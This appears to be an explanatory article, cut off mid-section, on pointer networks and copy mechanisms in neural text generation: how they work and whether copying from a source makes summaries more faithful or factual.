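# Pointer networks and copy mechanisms in neural text generation, and whether they improve factuality

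## How a language model picks its next word, and what factual means here

A language model produces text one word at a time, normally choosing each word from a fixed list. A copy mechanism also lets it take the next word directly from its input, such as a news article it has to summarise. Researchers added copy mechanisms to summarisers in 2016 and 2017, and scores rose. Most dropped them once the transformer, the design behind today's models, became standard, but several groups have brought them back since 2023. Some of these researchers also report fewer factual errors, which raises the question of whether copying is the reason.

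A copy mechanism changes how the model accesses its source, how it turns internal numbers into a choice of word in the last step of the computation, and what it learns from its mistakes. Any of these changes could produce better summaries. "Fewer factual errors" also tends to mean fewer disagreements with the source article, which does not necessarily make a summary more true. Telling these possibilities apart requires understanding how a model works without copying.

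### From text to probabilities

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most English tokens are whole words, but German tokens are often smaller. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example of a 12-word German title that is split into 27 tokens. A model's vocabulary is the complete list of tokens it can output. Early systems used whole words as tokens. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) describes a well-known copying summariser with a vocabulary of 50,000 words. Without its copy mechanism, it could not output any name outside that list. A model that uses word pieces can build such a name from several tokens.

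Most of the network, the backbone, turns the tokens so far into a list of D numbers, the hidden state. The output layer comes last. It holds one vector of D numbers for every token in the vocabulary. To score a token, the model multiplies the hidden state by that token's vector, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The resulting score is the token's logit. A function known as the softmax then converts all the logits into probabilities. With h for the hidden state and w for the token vectors, the probability of token v is

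$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(w_v \cdot h)}{\sum_u \exp(w_u \cdot h)}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Jurafsky and Martin give a toy example with a four-word vocabulary, in which the logits after "So long and thanks for" are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. The invented output-layer vectors in this table produce those logits from a two-number hidden state, (1, 2).

| Token | Vector in the output layer | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
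|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | (0.4, 0.4) | 1.2 | 3.32 | 0.44 |
| the | (0.1, 0.4) | 0.9 | 2.46 | 0.33 |
| your | (0.5, −0.2) | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.15 |
| that | (0.3, −0.4) | −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.08 |

The logit of "all" is 1 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.2. The exponentials add up to 7.5, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The model can output the most probable token, "all", or draw at random according to these probabilities, in which case "the" comes up about one time in three. Either way, it appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

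Two features of this step matter for everything that follows. The vectors in the output layer are the same for every text: training fixes them, and the vector for "the" does not depend on which article the model is summarising. And a short hidden state has to control a long list of probabilities. In the toy case two numbers set four probabilities. In the summariser that See and colleagues built, the hidden states had 256 numbers and the vocabulary 50,000 words. (Many papers call the output layer the softmax layer or the LM head.)

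### Attention, and where the source text sits

The backbone has to combine the information in the earlier text that bears on the next token into one hidden state. A transformer does this with attention. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate attention with the sentence opening "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". To build a vector for "it", the model compares that position with the earlier ones. "Chicken" and "road" receive large weights because "it" could refer to either, so the new vector draws mostly on the vectors for those two words.

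In detail, the model computes three vectors for each position by multiplying its current vector by three learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. The query of the current position i meets the key of every position j up to and including i. Their product, scaled down by the square root of the vectors' length, is a score, and a softmax over the scores gives weights that add up to 1:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

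Here d<sub>k</sub> is the length of the query and key vectors. If "chicken" had a weight of 0.5 and "road" 0.4, the output would include 0.5 times the value vector of "chicken" and 0.4 times that of "road". A transformer runs several of these computations in parallel in each layer and has roughly a dozen to a hundred layers.

An ordinary transformer already computes weights over earlier positions. Attention uses these weights to blend vectors, which must then pass through the output layer to produce a token. A pointer skips the output layer and treats such weights as the probabilities of outputting the tokens at those positions. This could be widely useful because text often repeats earlier tokens. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, report that about 60 per cent of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a popular collection of training text, have occurred earlier in the same context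 of some 4,000 tokens.

The text a model can copy from depends on its architecture. In an encoder-decoder, one network (the encoder) turns the source article into one vector per token, and a second (the decoder) writes the summary. In the transformer version, the decoder attends to both its own earlier output and the encoder's vectors (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2022, *A Survey of Natural Language Generation*). The 2017 summariser had the same layout but used recurrent networks, an older type that processes text one token at a time and carries a hidden state forward. Of the transformers used in later copying experiments, T5 and BART are encoder-decoders.

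GPT-2 and the large models behind current chatbots are decoder-only models, which use one network to continue one running text. For summarization, that text starts with the article, perhaps followed by a cue such as "TL;DR", and the model writes the summary as the continuation. A decoder-only model can copy from anything earlier in the text, including what it has just written, whereas copying in an encoder-decoder usually means copying from the article.

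### What the model learns from

Training uses existing text, where the right answer is the token that comes next. The loss at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If the toy sentence continues with "the", the loss is −ln 0.33, or about 1.11. The gradient measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each number in the model, and training nudges every number in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient at each logit is the model's probability minus the correct one, which is 1 for "the" and 0 for the rest. This gives 0.44, −0.67, 0.15 and 0.08. The signal then passes back through the output layer, which multiplies each of these four numbers by its token's vector and adds the results, so the backbone receives only two numbers, (0.21, −0.15).

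Perplexity is the usual measure of how well a model predicts text it did not see in training. It is the exponential of the average loss, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, the same as if it were choosing at random among four tokens each time. Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexities are hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently. Perplexity also doesn't measure factual accuracy, since a model can predict a false sentence very well.

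### Faithful, factual and extractive

A summary is faithful if its source supports everything in it, and factual if everything in it is true. A summary can have either property without the other. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) uses a BBC article about the politician Zac Goldsmith as its running example. The article covers his selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London but never gives the year of the election. The journalist's one-line summary gives the year as 2016, which is correct but not supported by the article. According to the article, Goldsmith won 70 per cent of the 9,227 votes. If the BBC had printed 7 per cent by mistake, a summary that repeated that figure would have been faithful but wrong.

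Maynez and colleagues count any part of a summary that the source doesn't support as a hallucination, even if it is true. They distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which misuse material from the source, from extrinsic ones, which add information that isn't in it. They think true additions are welcome, since people who write summaries also draw on background knowledge, but they note that the field has not agreed on this. In their study, though, more than 90 per cent of the extrinsic hallucinations were false.

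Papers use these terms differently. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) uses "factual consistency" to mean agreement with the source, and notes that this does not guarantee truth. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (Chang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) has "factuality" in its full title, but the score it highlights for factuality also compares the summary with its source. Both papers are therefore concerned with faithfulness. Copying by itself could plausibly improve only faithfulness, because a model that copies from a mistaken article copies the mistake.

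Extractiveness is the share of the output that comes word for word from the source. An extractive summariser assembles passages, usually whole sentences, from the article, while an abstractive one can use new words and phrasings. A model with a copy mechanism can do both, and the more often it copies, the more extractive its output is. A summary can take its words from the source and still be unfaithful. Kryściński and colleagues give the example of an article about a woman whom the police had taken into custody after someone left her quadriplegic son in the woods. A summariser attached the mother's name and age to the son, making a false claim with words that were nearly all in the article.

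### The measures and the news articles

*ROUGE* (2004) describes the standard score for summaries, also called ROUGE, which counts the words and word sequences that a machine's summary shares with summaries by human writers. It does not check the summary's claims. In the study by Maynez and colleagues, a pointer-generator, which has a copy mechanism, produced a summary of the Goldsmith article in which "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had already become mayor. The party, the first name and the result were all wrong, but the summary still scored 45.7 out of 100 on single-word overlap.

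FactCC is an imperfect measure of faithfulness. It is a classifier that compares a summary sentence with the whole source article and labels the sentence consistent or inconsistent. Kryściński and colleagues trained it on sentences from news articles. They made consistent examples by leaving sentences intact or paraphrasing them with translation software, and inconsistent ones by swapping names, numbers or pronouns or by adding or removing a "not".

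Two collections of news articles supply most of the test material. CNN/Daily Mail pairs articles with summaries of three or four sentences. The version that See and colleagues used has 287,226 training pairs, with articles averaging 781 tokens and summaries averaging 56. *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) introduced XSum, which contains 226,711 BBC articles, each with a single-sentence summary. That sentence is the article's introduction, which the researchers separated from the rest.

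How well copying can work depends on the collection. Narayan and colleagues found that 36 per cent of the distinct words in XSum summaries do not occur in the article, against 17 per cent for both CNN and the Daily Mail. In tests by See and colleagues on CNN/Daily Mail, reprinting an article's first three sentences scored 40.3 on single-word ROUGE, slightly above their best copying model. On XSum, the first remaining sentence scores 16.3. Copying therefore scores well on CNN/Daily Mail whether or not it prevents errors. XSum's introductions often contain true details that appear nowhere else in the article, like the year in the Goldsmith case, so a model trained on them learns to add details that its source does not support.

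### The rival explanations

See and colleagues credited the gains from copying to direct access to the source, which lets a model reproduce a name or a number instead of reconstructing it. After transformers became common, many researchers considered the pointer redundant because attention layers can learn to copy without one. Chang and colleagues attribute most of the pointer's benefit to getting around a limit in the output layer called the softmax bottleneck. The hidden state has far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has words, so the output layer cannot express every set of probabilities. In *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026), Godey and Artzi describe a gradient bottleneck in the same layer, where most of the training signal is lost before it reaches the rest of the model. They later attributed the success of their own copying models mainly to easing this bottleneck. Murugan, in *Does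 the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (2026), disputes that compressing the gradient in this way does any harm.

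## How pointer and copy mechanisms work

A pointer alone can output only words from the input. Most text needs other words too, so almost every design after the first combines a pointer with an ordinary output layer. These designs differ mostly in how they divide the probability between the two.

### The Pointer Network

Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly (2015) introduced the first pointer in *Pointer Networks*, for tasks whose answers are lists of input items, and used it to solve geometry problems. One was finding the convex hull of a set of points in a plane, meaning the points that a rubber band around the whole set would touch. For one set of ten points, the correct output was 2, 4, 3, 5, 6, 7, 2, which lists the corners counter-clockwise and returns to the start. They also tried the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities) and Delaunay triangulation,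 which joins points into triangles so that no triangle's surrounding circle contains another point.

An ordinary output layer has one vector for each possible output. A model with ten outputs cannot select an eleventh point, so Vinyals and colleagues would have had to train a separate model for each number of points. Outputting coordinates instead would not help much, because they might not match any of the input points.

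Their solution was a recurrent encoder-decoder with the last step changed. The encoder produces a vector e<sub>j</sub> for each point j. At output step i the decoder has a state d<sub>i</sub>, and the model scores every point against it:

$$u_j = v \cdot \tanh(W_1 e_j + W_2 d_i), \qquad p(\text{position } j) = \operatorname{softmax}_j(u_j)$$

The model learns the vector v and the two matrices during training. Recurrent networks of the time already used this formula to compute attention, whereas a transformer would multiply a query by a key. Attention normally then averages the vectors, but the Pointer Network skips this and outputs a position in the input. It feeds the coordinates of that point into the next step. The softmax runs over the input positions, so it has one entry per point, whether there are ten points or 500.

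Attention averages word vectors, which can lose the information needed to copy a specific word. *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (Merity, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a text in which "January" and "March" both fit. Attention that weights them equally may produce a vector closest to "February", whereas a pointer can only return "January" or "March".

When finding the convex hull of 50 points, a recurrent network without attention was exactly right 1.9 per cent of the time, one with attention 38.9 per cent and the Pointer Network 72.6 per cent. A single Pointer Network trained on 5 to 50 points could also process 500. It got only 1.3 per cent of those hulls exactly right, though its polygons covered 99.2 per cent of the true area. Pointer Networks generalised less well to longer inputs in the travelling salesman problem, where one trained on up to 20 cities produced tours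 of 50 cities that were about a third longer than those of a standard approximation algorithm.

### The pointer softmax: a switch with labels

A Pointer Network can only select items from its input, so it is unsuitable for summaries and translations, which usually need words that don't appear there. In *Pointing the Unknown Words*, Gulcehre, Ahn and colleagues (2016) added the option of generating a word from a fixed vocabulary instead.

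Early copy mechanisms were designed to address the limited vocabulary of text generation systems. Systems at the time kept a list of the most frequent words and replaced all others with the placeholder UNK, so a summary could read "UNK says" where the article had a name. A longer list includes more names, but most of the added words are so rare that the model has few chances to learn good vectors for them.

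The pointer softmax has an ordinary output layer over the shortlist, a pointer over the source positions and a small switching network. The switching network gives a probability d that the next word should come from the shortlist. With α<sub>j</sub> for the pointer's weight on source position j, the candidates score

$$\text{shortlist word } w:\; d \cdot p_{\text{short}}(w), \qquad \text{source position } j:\; (1-d)\cdot \alpha_j$$

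and the model outputs the single candidate with the highest score. It doesn't add scores together, even when a word is on the shortlist and in the source, or appears in the source twice. Shi, Keneshloo and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Abstractive Text Summarization with Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, a survey, call this a hard switch, because each output comes entirely from one side or the other.

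Training requires labels for the switch and the pointer. For headline writing, Gulcehre and colleagues replaced every word that occurred fewer than five times with UNK. When a replaced word in a headline also appeared in the source, they labelled that step as a copy and recorded the position of the word's first occurrence. This yielded only 2.7 copies per 100 training examples. In another version, they labelled names and other entities, which yielded 161 per 100. For English-to-French translation, they also used a dictionary so that the model could point at an English word whose French equivalent was missing from the shortlist.

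In one example, the source reported that the Chinese weightlifter Tang Gonghong had set a world record. The model wrote the full name, as intended, while the reference headline had only "tang" and a placeholder because its rare words had been replaced. In a synthetic test, the model had to name the rarest word in a sequence of seven, drawn from a vocabulary of 600. It made errors in 17.4 per cent of cases with pointers for the 60 rarest words, and in 48.2 per cent with an ordinary softmax over all 600.

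The labels also limit what the pointer learns. See and colleagues objected that a pointer trained only on unknown words or entities doesn't help with rare words that are in the vocabulary.

### CopyNet: one softmax for both

*Incorporating Copying Mechanism in Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (Gu, Lu and colleagues, 2016) describes a model that uses neither labels nor a switch. The model was intended for conversation as well as summarization. When someone introduces herself as Chandralekha, for example, the natural reply repeats her name, even if the listener has never heard it before.

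Their model, CopyNet, computes two kinds of score. Each vocabulary word v gets an ordinary logit ψ<sub>g</sub>(v) for generating it. Each source position j gets a score ψ<sub>c</sub>(j) for copying from it, which the model computes from the encoder's vector at that position and the decoder's state. All the scores then go into one softmax:

$$p(w) = \frac{1}{Z}\Big(e^{\psi_g(w)} + \sum_{j:\,x_j = w} e^{\psi_c(j)}\Big), \qquad Z = \sum_{v} e^{\psi_g(v)} + \sum_{j} e^{\psi_c(j)}$$

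Here x<sub>j</sub> is the word at position j. The first term is zero for a source word outside the vocabulary, and the sum is zero for a vocabulary word that isn't in the source. A word that appears several times in the source receives probability from all its occurrences.

Because copying and generation share Z, raising any copy score lowers the probability of generation. The model learns to divide probability between them through ordinary training, since when the correct next word appears in the source, raising its copy score lowers the loss. The drawback is that nothing directly sets the total amount of copying. Godey and Artzi note that in a shared softmax the share of copying grows with the number of visible positions. Suppose the exponentials for generation add up to 100 and each source position contributes 1. Copying then gets 20 per cent of the probability with a 25-word source and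 80 per cent with a 400-word source, unless the model learns to adjust its scores.

CopyNet also has a mechanism for copying phrases, called the selective read. After copying a word, the decoder receives both that word's own vector and the encoder's vector for the word's position in the source. The encoder's vector carries information about location, so the next step can favour the word immediately to the right. Gu and colleagues found that a trained CopyNet could copy fairly long runs of unknown words, even though it had no information about their meaning. They took this as strong evidence that it was tracking location, but acknowledged that the exact strategy is hard to verify.

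One test of exact copying used artificial rules that required the model to repeat random strings of up to 15 symbols inside a fixed pattern. With one string to repeat, CopyNet got 93.7 per cent of the outputs entirely right, compared with 69.4 per cent for an encoder-decoder with attention and 3.3 per cent for one without. With two strings, the scores fell to 77.5, 2.6 and 0 per cent respectively. The encoder-decoder with attention was a recurrent network with a single attention layer, so its poor scores don't carry over to transformers.

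### The pointer sentinel: a gate inside the pointer

Language models that continue a text have no separate source to copy from. Merity and colleagues let a recurrent language model point to words in its own recent context, a window that can span hundreds of words.

The model turns its current hidden state h into a query q = tanh(Wh + b) and takes the dot product of q with the hidden state h<sub>i</sub> at each position in the window. The window includes the current position, and the dot product of a vector with itself is large, so using h itself as the query would heavily bias the pointer towards repeating the latest word.

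The gate comes from one additional entry in the pointer's softmax. This entry, the sentinel, has a learned vector s in place of a hidden state:

$$(a_1, \dots, a_L, g) = \operatorname{softmax}(q \cdot h_1, \dots, q \cdot h_L, q \cdot s)$$

$$p(w) = g\, p_{\text{vocab}}(w) + \sum_{i:\,x_i = w} a_i$$

The weight g on the sentinel goes to the ordinary output layer, whose probabilities are p<sub>vocab</sub>. The weight on each earlier position goes to the word at that position. If one earlier word matches the query well, its weight rises and g falls automatically.

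Merity and colleagues objected that the switching network in the pointer softmax works from fixed-size hidden vectors, which cannot record which words the last few hundred positions contain or when a particular word drops out of the window. With a sentinel, the gate depends on a comparison with every position in the window.

The sum over positions also removes the need to label one occurrence as correct. If "Obama" appears in two earlier sentences and is the right next word, the loss is the same whichever "Obama" the pointer puts its weight on. In the pointer softmax, the label was always the first occurrence, even where a later one fitted the context better.

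### The pointer-generator

See and colleagues combined a separate gate, as in the pointer softmax, with CopyNet's summing and label-free training. According to Shi and colleagues, many later summarisers used this model as their base.

At each step the decoder computes attention weights a<sub>j</sub> over the article and uses them in the ordinary way, to form an average h* of the encoder's vectors. The model then calculates a gate, p<sub>gen</sub>, from h*, the decoder's state s and the vector x of the previous word:

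$$p_{\text{gen}} = \sigma(w_h \cdot h^* + w_s \cdot s + w_x \cdot x + b)$$

The sigmoid function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The probability of the next word is

$$P(w) = (1 - p_{\text{gen}}) \sum_{j:\,w_j = w} a_j \;+\; p_{\text{gen}}\, P_{\text{vocab}}(w)$$

where w<sub>j</sub> is the word at position j of the article. The first term is the share from copying and the second the share from generating. The same attention weights serve for reading and for copying, while CopyNet computes them separately. That makes the addition very cheap: the gate added 1,153 learned numbers to a model of about 21.5 million.

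Suppose the source text is "Buhari defeated Jonathan Buhari", and its words have attention weights of 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. If p<sub>gen</sub> is 0.3, copying gets a weight of 0.7. "Buhari" is outside the vocabulary, and the output layer gives "Jonathan" a probability of 0.1.

| Next word | From generating | From copying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buhari | 0.3 × 0 = 0 | 0.7 × (0.5 + 0.2) = 0.49 | 0.49 |
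| Jonathan | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.17 |
| All other words | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | 0.34 |

The output layer could not have produced the most probable word. The probability of "Jonathan" combines generation and copying, whereas a hard switch would use only one of them.

Adding up a word's occurrences can change which word ranks first. If the attention weights were 0.3, 0.1, 0.35 and 0.25, the pointer softmax with the same gate would rank "Jonathan" (0.7 × 0.35 = 0.245) above either occurrence of "Buhari" (0.21 and 0.175). The pointer-generator would give "Buhari" 0.385 and "Jonathan" 0.275.

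The example also shows how the gate can learn without labels. The loss is −ln P(w) for the correct word, and its slope with respect to p<sub>gen</sub> is

$$\frac{\partial\,(-\ln P(w))}{\partial\, p_{\text{gen}}} = \frac{\sum_{j:\,w_j = w} a_j - P_{\text{vocab}}(w)}{P(w)}$$

If "Jonathan" is correct, the slope is (0.2 − 0.1) / 0.17, or about 0.59, which is positive, so training lowers p<sub>gen</sub> and shifts weight to copying. If the correct word does not appear in the source, the slope is negative, and training shifts weight to generating. In both cases the gate moves towards whichever method, copying or generating, gave the correct word more probability.

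In See and colleagues' summariser, p<sub>gen</sub> rose from about 0.30 to about 0.53 during training. When the trained model wrote summaries, the average was only 0.17, which left 83 per cent of the weight for copying. They think this is probably because the model is given the previous words of a human summary at every step in training, but must continue from its own words at test time. p<sub>gen</sub> was highest at the start of sentences, at the joins between copied fragments, and at full stops that cut a copied sentence short.

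### Coverage, a separate remedy for repetition

Attention has no built-in record of which source words it has already focused on, and models with a pointer often repeat themselves. *Modeling Coverage for Neural Machine Translation* (Tu, Lu and colleagues, 2016) addressed the same problem in a system that translated one Chinese word as "closed" twice and skipped another. Its method, called coverage, keeps a running record of past attention to each source word, in the simplest version a sum, and feeds it back into the attention calculation. See and colleagues adopted the sum and added a penalty to the loss. The penalty is the smaller of the current weight and the accumulated weight at each source position, added up over all positions. After one step with weights of 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, repeating the same weights gives a penalty of 1, while moving to 0, 0.9, 0.1 and 0 gives a penalty of 0.2.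 Without the penalty, the running sum did not noticeably reduce repetition. Coverage works with or without a pointer, so any improvement it brings to a pointer-generator is not evidence that copying helps.

### Copying in transformers

The recurrent summarisers had one set of attention weights per step, and it was obvious which weights to reuse. A transformer has many attention heads, spread over many layers. Goodman, Lan and Soricut (2019), in *Multi-stage Pretraining for Abstractive Summarization*, followed an earlier copying transformer in reserving a single head of the attention from decoder to encoder as the pointer. But they mixed the scores instead of the probabilities. With y(w) for the ordinary logit of word w and â<sub>i</sub> for the reserved head's score at position i before its softmax,

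$$P(w) = \operatorname{softmax}_w\Big(p_{\text{gen}}\, y(w) + (1-p_{\text{gen}})\sum_{i:\,x_i=w} \hat{a}_i\Big)$$

The model can still copy, but generating and copying no longer have separate probabilities to read off and compare.

The Copy-Paste head of Godey and Artzi instead gives a decoder-only transformer a pointer of its own. It sits beside the output layer and points at any earlier token. From the final hidden state h<sub>t</sub> at the current position t, it computes a query q<sub>t</sub> = W<sub>Q</sub>h<sub>t</sub>. Every position τ up to and including t has a key k<sub>τ</sub> = W<sub>K</sub>h<sub>τ</sub>. The weights follow as in ordinary attention, and the head adds them up for each token v:

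$$\alpha_t(\tau) = \operatorname{softmax}_{\tau}\left(\frac{k_\tau \cdot q_t}{\sqrt{D}}\right), \qquad p_{\text{CP}}(v) = \sum_{\tau \le t:\, x_\tau = v} \alpha_t(\tau)$$

Two devices set the gate. The output layer has one extra entry, a special copy token, which never appears in the text. The probability that the output layer gives it, c<sub>t</sub>, is the weight for opening the copy route. The pointer in turn has an extra key, the sink, which belongs to no position. The weight on the sink, s<sub>t</sub>, hands that part of the choice back to the output layer. The full mixture is

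$$p(v) = (1-\lambda_t)\, p_{\text{LM}}(v) + \lambda_t\, p_{\text{CP}}(v), \qquad \lambda_t = c_t(1 - s_t)$$

where p<sub>LM</sub> is the output layer's distribution over the real vocabulary, without the copy token, and the weights α<sub>t</sub> cover only real positions, without the sink. A copy token at 0.8 and a sink at 0.125 would give λ<sub>t</sub> = 0.7, the same weight on copying as in the Buhari example. Training uses only the usual next-token loss on p, with no labels for copying.

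The sink resembles the sentinel of Merity and colleagues, but their sentinel alone serves as the gate, so the model must score every position before it can determine how much to copy. The copy token provides that amount in advance. To sample a token, the model first draws from the vocabulary plus the copy token. It computes the pointer's weights only if it draws the copy token, and if it then draws the sink, it samples from the ordinary distribution. This procedure gives exactly the probabilities of the full mixture.

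A similar shortcut works when the model always outputs the most probable token. Copying can add at most c<sub>t</sub> to any token's probability, so it cannot change the output if the top token's lead in the output layer is large enough. Suppose the two best tokens have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.1 and the copy token has 0.2. The lead, after scaling by 1 − 0.2, is 0.48, which is more than the 0.2 that copying can add.

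The sink is included because the copy token can open the route even when the context holds nothing suitable to copy. The sink helped most in models with short attention windows. It lowered perplexity by about 0.3 points with a window of 32 tokens and made no difference with windows of 512 or more. Godey and Artzi suggest that a backbone with a short window has less information about whether the next token is in the context to be copied.

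In a trained model with 135 million parameters, the copy token averaged 0.21 and the sink 0.57, and the effective weight on copying was about 0.09. The pointer-generator's summaries had a much higher weight of 0.83, but this model was predicting general web text rather than summarising news articles. The head added little overhead here too. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, it increased the parameter count by 0.5 per cent and slowed training by about 3 per cent.

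### The designs compared

| Design | What it points at | What sets the gate | Labels for copying in training? | Can it output unknown words? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer Network | Input items | No gate; it always points | Yes: the correct answer is a list of positions | It has no vocabulary and can output any input item |
| Pointer softmax | Source words | A switching network; each output comes from one side only | Yes, for the switch and the position | Yes, from the source |
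| CopyNet | Source words | No separate gate; all scores compete in one softmax | No | Yes, from the source |
| Pointer sentinel | The last L words of the same text | The weight on the sentinel | No | In principle, but a placeholder had replaced them in the test texts |
| Pointer-generator | Source words | A sigmoid of the attention average, the decoder's state and the previous word | No | Yes, from the source |
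| Copy-Paste head | All earlier tokens of the same text | The copy token, reduced by the sink | No | The output layer can already spell them in word pieces |

Unknown words were the main reason for building the pointer softmax and a major reason for building CopyNet and the pointer-generator. Word pieces have since removed that problem, so any benefit of a pointer in a current model must come from something else. The exact form of the gate seems to matter little. Godey and Artzi trained a sigmoid gate, a shared softmax and their own head on the same backbones and found only small differences in perplexity. They chose the copy token and the sink for convenience.

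## The case that copying from the source makes text more accurate

Researchers wanted early copying models to get names, numbers and other details right. A pointer let a model output words outside its vocabulary, and researchers also expected it to reduce mistakes with words inside the vocabulary. A standard model has to rebuild each word from a vector and may produce a similar word instead, whereas a pointer only has to find the word in the source.

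### Why rebuilding a word can go wrong

Merity and colleagues illustrated the problem with a text that introduces a new person and repeats the name two paragraphs later. A recurrent network has to encode the name in its hidden state, keep it there while processing many other words, and then decode it. The hidden state has limited capacity, so information gets lost, especially for rare words. Attention lets the model look back at the name's position, but it retrieves a vector and not the word itself. Gu and colleagues argued that such models rely on a representation of meaning, which may be too imprecise for names and dates. They likened copying to rote memorisation, which requires less understanding but keeps the exact wording.

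*Incorporating Discrete Translation Lexicons into Neural Machine Translation* (Arthur, Neubig and Nakamura, 2016) describes an English-Japanese system that translated "I come from Tunisia" into the Japanese for "I'm from Norway". Neural networks give similar words similar vectors. This usually helps, because what a model learns about "dog" also applies to "cat", but it can also lead the model to pick a word that fits the sentence and does not match the source.

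An output layer can confuse words whose vectors are similar. Suppose the vector for "Tunisia" is (2, 1), the vector for "Norway" is (2, 0.9) and the hidden state is (1, 2). The logits are then 4 and 3.8, which makes "Tunisia" only 1.22 times as probable as "Norway". A model that samples from these probabilities would choose "Norway" in 45 per cent of the cases where it chose one of the two. When summarising an article about Tunisia, a pointer would give "Norway" no probability unless the word appeared in the article.

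A pointer cannot copy an English name into Japanese, so Arthur and colleagues gave their system a bilingual dictionary instead. At each step, the attention weights determined which source words' dictionary entries the system used to adjust its logits. The share of rare words it recovered rose from 17 to 50 per cent on travel phrases, but only from 17.7 to 19.3 per cent on Wikipedia articles about Kyoto. This supports the diagnosis, though the size of the benefit depends on the text.

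A pointer can only copy names that appear in the context, but it can still confuse one with another. In one of Merity and colleagues' examples, the next word after "gen." was "noriega", but the pointer chose "Douglas", the name of a general mentioned 97 words earlier.

### Unknown words and rare words

Gulcehre and colleagues distinguish unknown words, which are missing from the vocabulary, from rare words, which are in it but for which the model has learned poor vectors. Both appear in the best-known example from See and colleagues, a CNN article about Muhammadu Buhari winning Nigeria's presidential election. Buhari told CNN that his administration would be able to thwart criminals who contributed to the country's instability. The summariser without a pointer replaced his name with two UNK placeholders, because neither word was in its vocabulary. It also wrote that his administration was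 confident it could "destabilize nigeria's economy", nearly the opposite of what he had said. "Thwart" was in the vocabulary but rare. The version with a pointer got both the name and the verb right.

The same summariser used "thwart" correctly in its next sentence, so it had learned a usable vector for the word. The word's rarity made an error more likely but not inevitable.

See and colleagues give further examples of errors by the model without a pointer. It turned a New Zealand rugby player into a Dutch one, the comedian Cecily Strong into Mariah Carey, and a plan to provide childcare for 600,000 children into one for 25. In a presentation of the work, they gave another example, in which the model dated the Rio Olympics to 2015 and the pointer corrected the year to 2016. Some of these errors involve only common words, such as "Dutch" and "2015" and the words they replaced. The argument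 about rebuilding words from vectors applies to these errors, but the argument about poorly trained vectors does not.

### The summarisation results of 2017

See and colleagues compared their models on CNN/Daily Mail. In this table, ROUGE-1 counts words shared with the human summary, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words. METEOR measures overlap too, but also gives credit for synonyms, paraphrases and other forms of the same word.

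| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pointer, vocabulary of 150,000 | 30.49 | 11.17 | 12.86 |
| No pointer, vocabulary of 50,000 | 31.33 | 11.81 | 13.20 |
| Pointer-generator | 36.44 | 15.66 | 16.65 |
| Pointer-generator with coverage | 39.53 | 17.28 | 18.72 |
| First three sentences of the article | 40.34 | 17.70 | 22.21 |

The pointer raised ROUGE-1 by 5.1 points with hardly any extra parameters. Adding coverage, a mechanism to reduce repetition, raised it another 3.1 points after only 3,000 more training steps, but See and colleagues did not report results for coverage without a pointer.

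Tripling the vocabulary made the scores slightly worse. This fits the idea that having a word in the vocabulary is not enough for a model to use it correctly. But the scores may also have dropped because a larger output layer is harder to train, and that model took almost nine days to train.

The pointer-generator also learned faster. It needed fewer than 230,000 training steps, or a little over three days, while the model with the same vocabulary and no pointer trained for about 600,000 steps over four and a half days. Direct access to the source could explain the difference, because a model that can copy from the start has less to learn. The pointer also changes the training signal that reaches the rest of the network, which could speed up learning too.

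### Language modelling: gains without unknown words

Merity and colleagues tested their pointer on next-word prediction, using the Penn Treebank (a small collection of news text) and WikiText-2 (a set of Wikipedia articles they assembled). Their network had two recurrent layers with hidden states of 650 numbers, and the pointer could reach back 100 words. On the Penn Treebank, the pointer lowered perplexity from 80.6 to 70.9, which means it raised the probability of the correct words by about 14 per cent on average (a geometric mean). On WikiText-2, perplexity fell from 100.9 to 80.8, a gain of about 25 per cent. Another group's network of the same size, without a pointer, reached 96.3 on WikiText-2, which was somewhat better than Merity and colleagues' baseline but still much worse than their pointer network.

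The pointer model, with 21 million parameters, also beat a 66-million-parameter network that had reached a perplexity of 73.4 on the Penn Treebank by averaging its predictions over many runs.

These gains cannot have come from copying words outside the vocabulary, such as new names, because both collections replaced every such word with a placeholder. The improvement was largest for rare words. For example, the model relied almost entirely on the pointer to predict "Rosenthal", a name that occurred three times in the training text and had last appeared 65 words earlier.

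Predictions of common words also improved, which the rare-word argument doesn't predict. The pointer helped with "said", with units such as tons, and with "billion" when that word had appeared recently. Merity and colleagues suggested reasons for the overall gain. The hidden state may have more room for other information once the pointer handles some of the predictions. A pointer may single out one word more sharply than a softmax over the whole vocabulary. And during training, the gradient can flow directly to earlier occurrences of the correct word. They did not test these explanations separately, and only some of them involve direct access to the source.

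### CopyNet: gains when models write in characters

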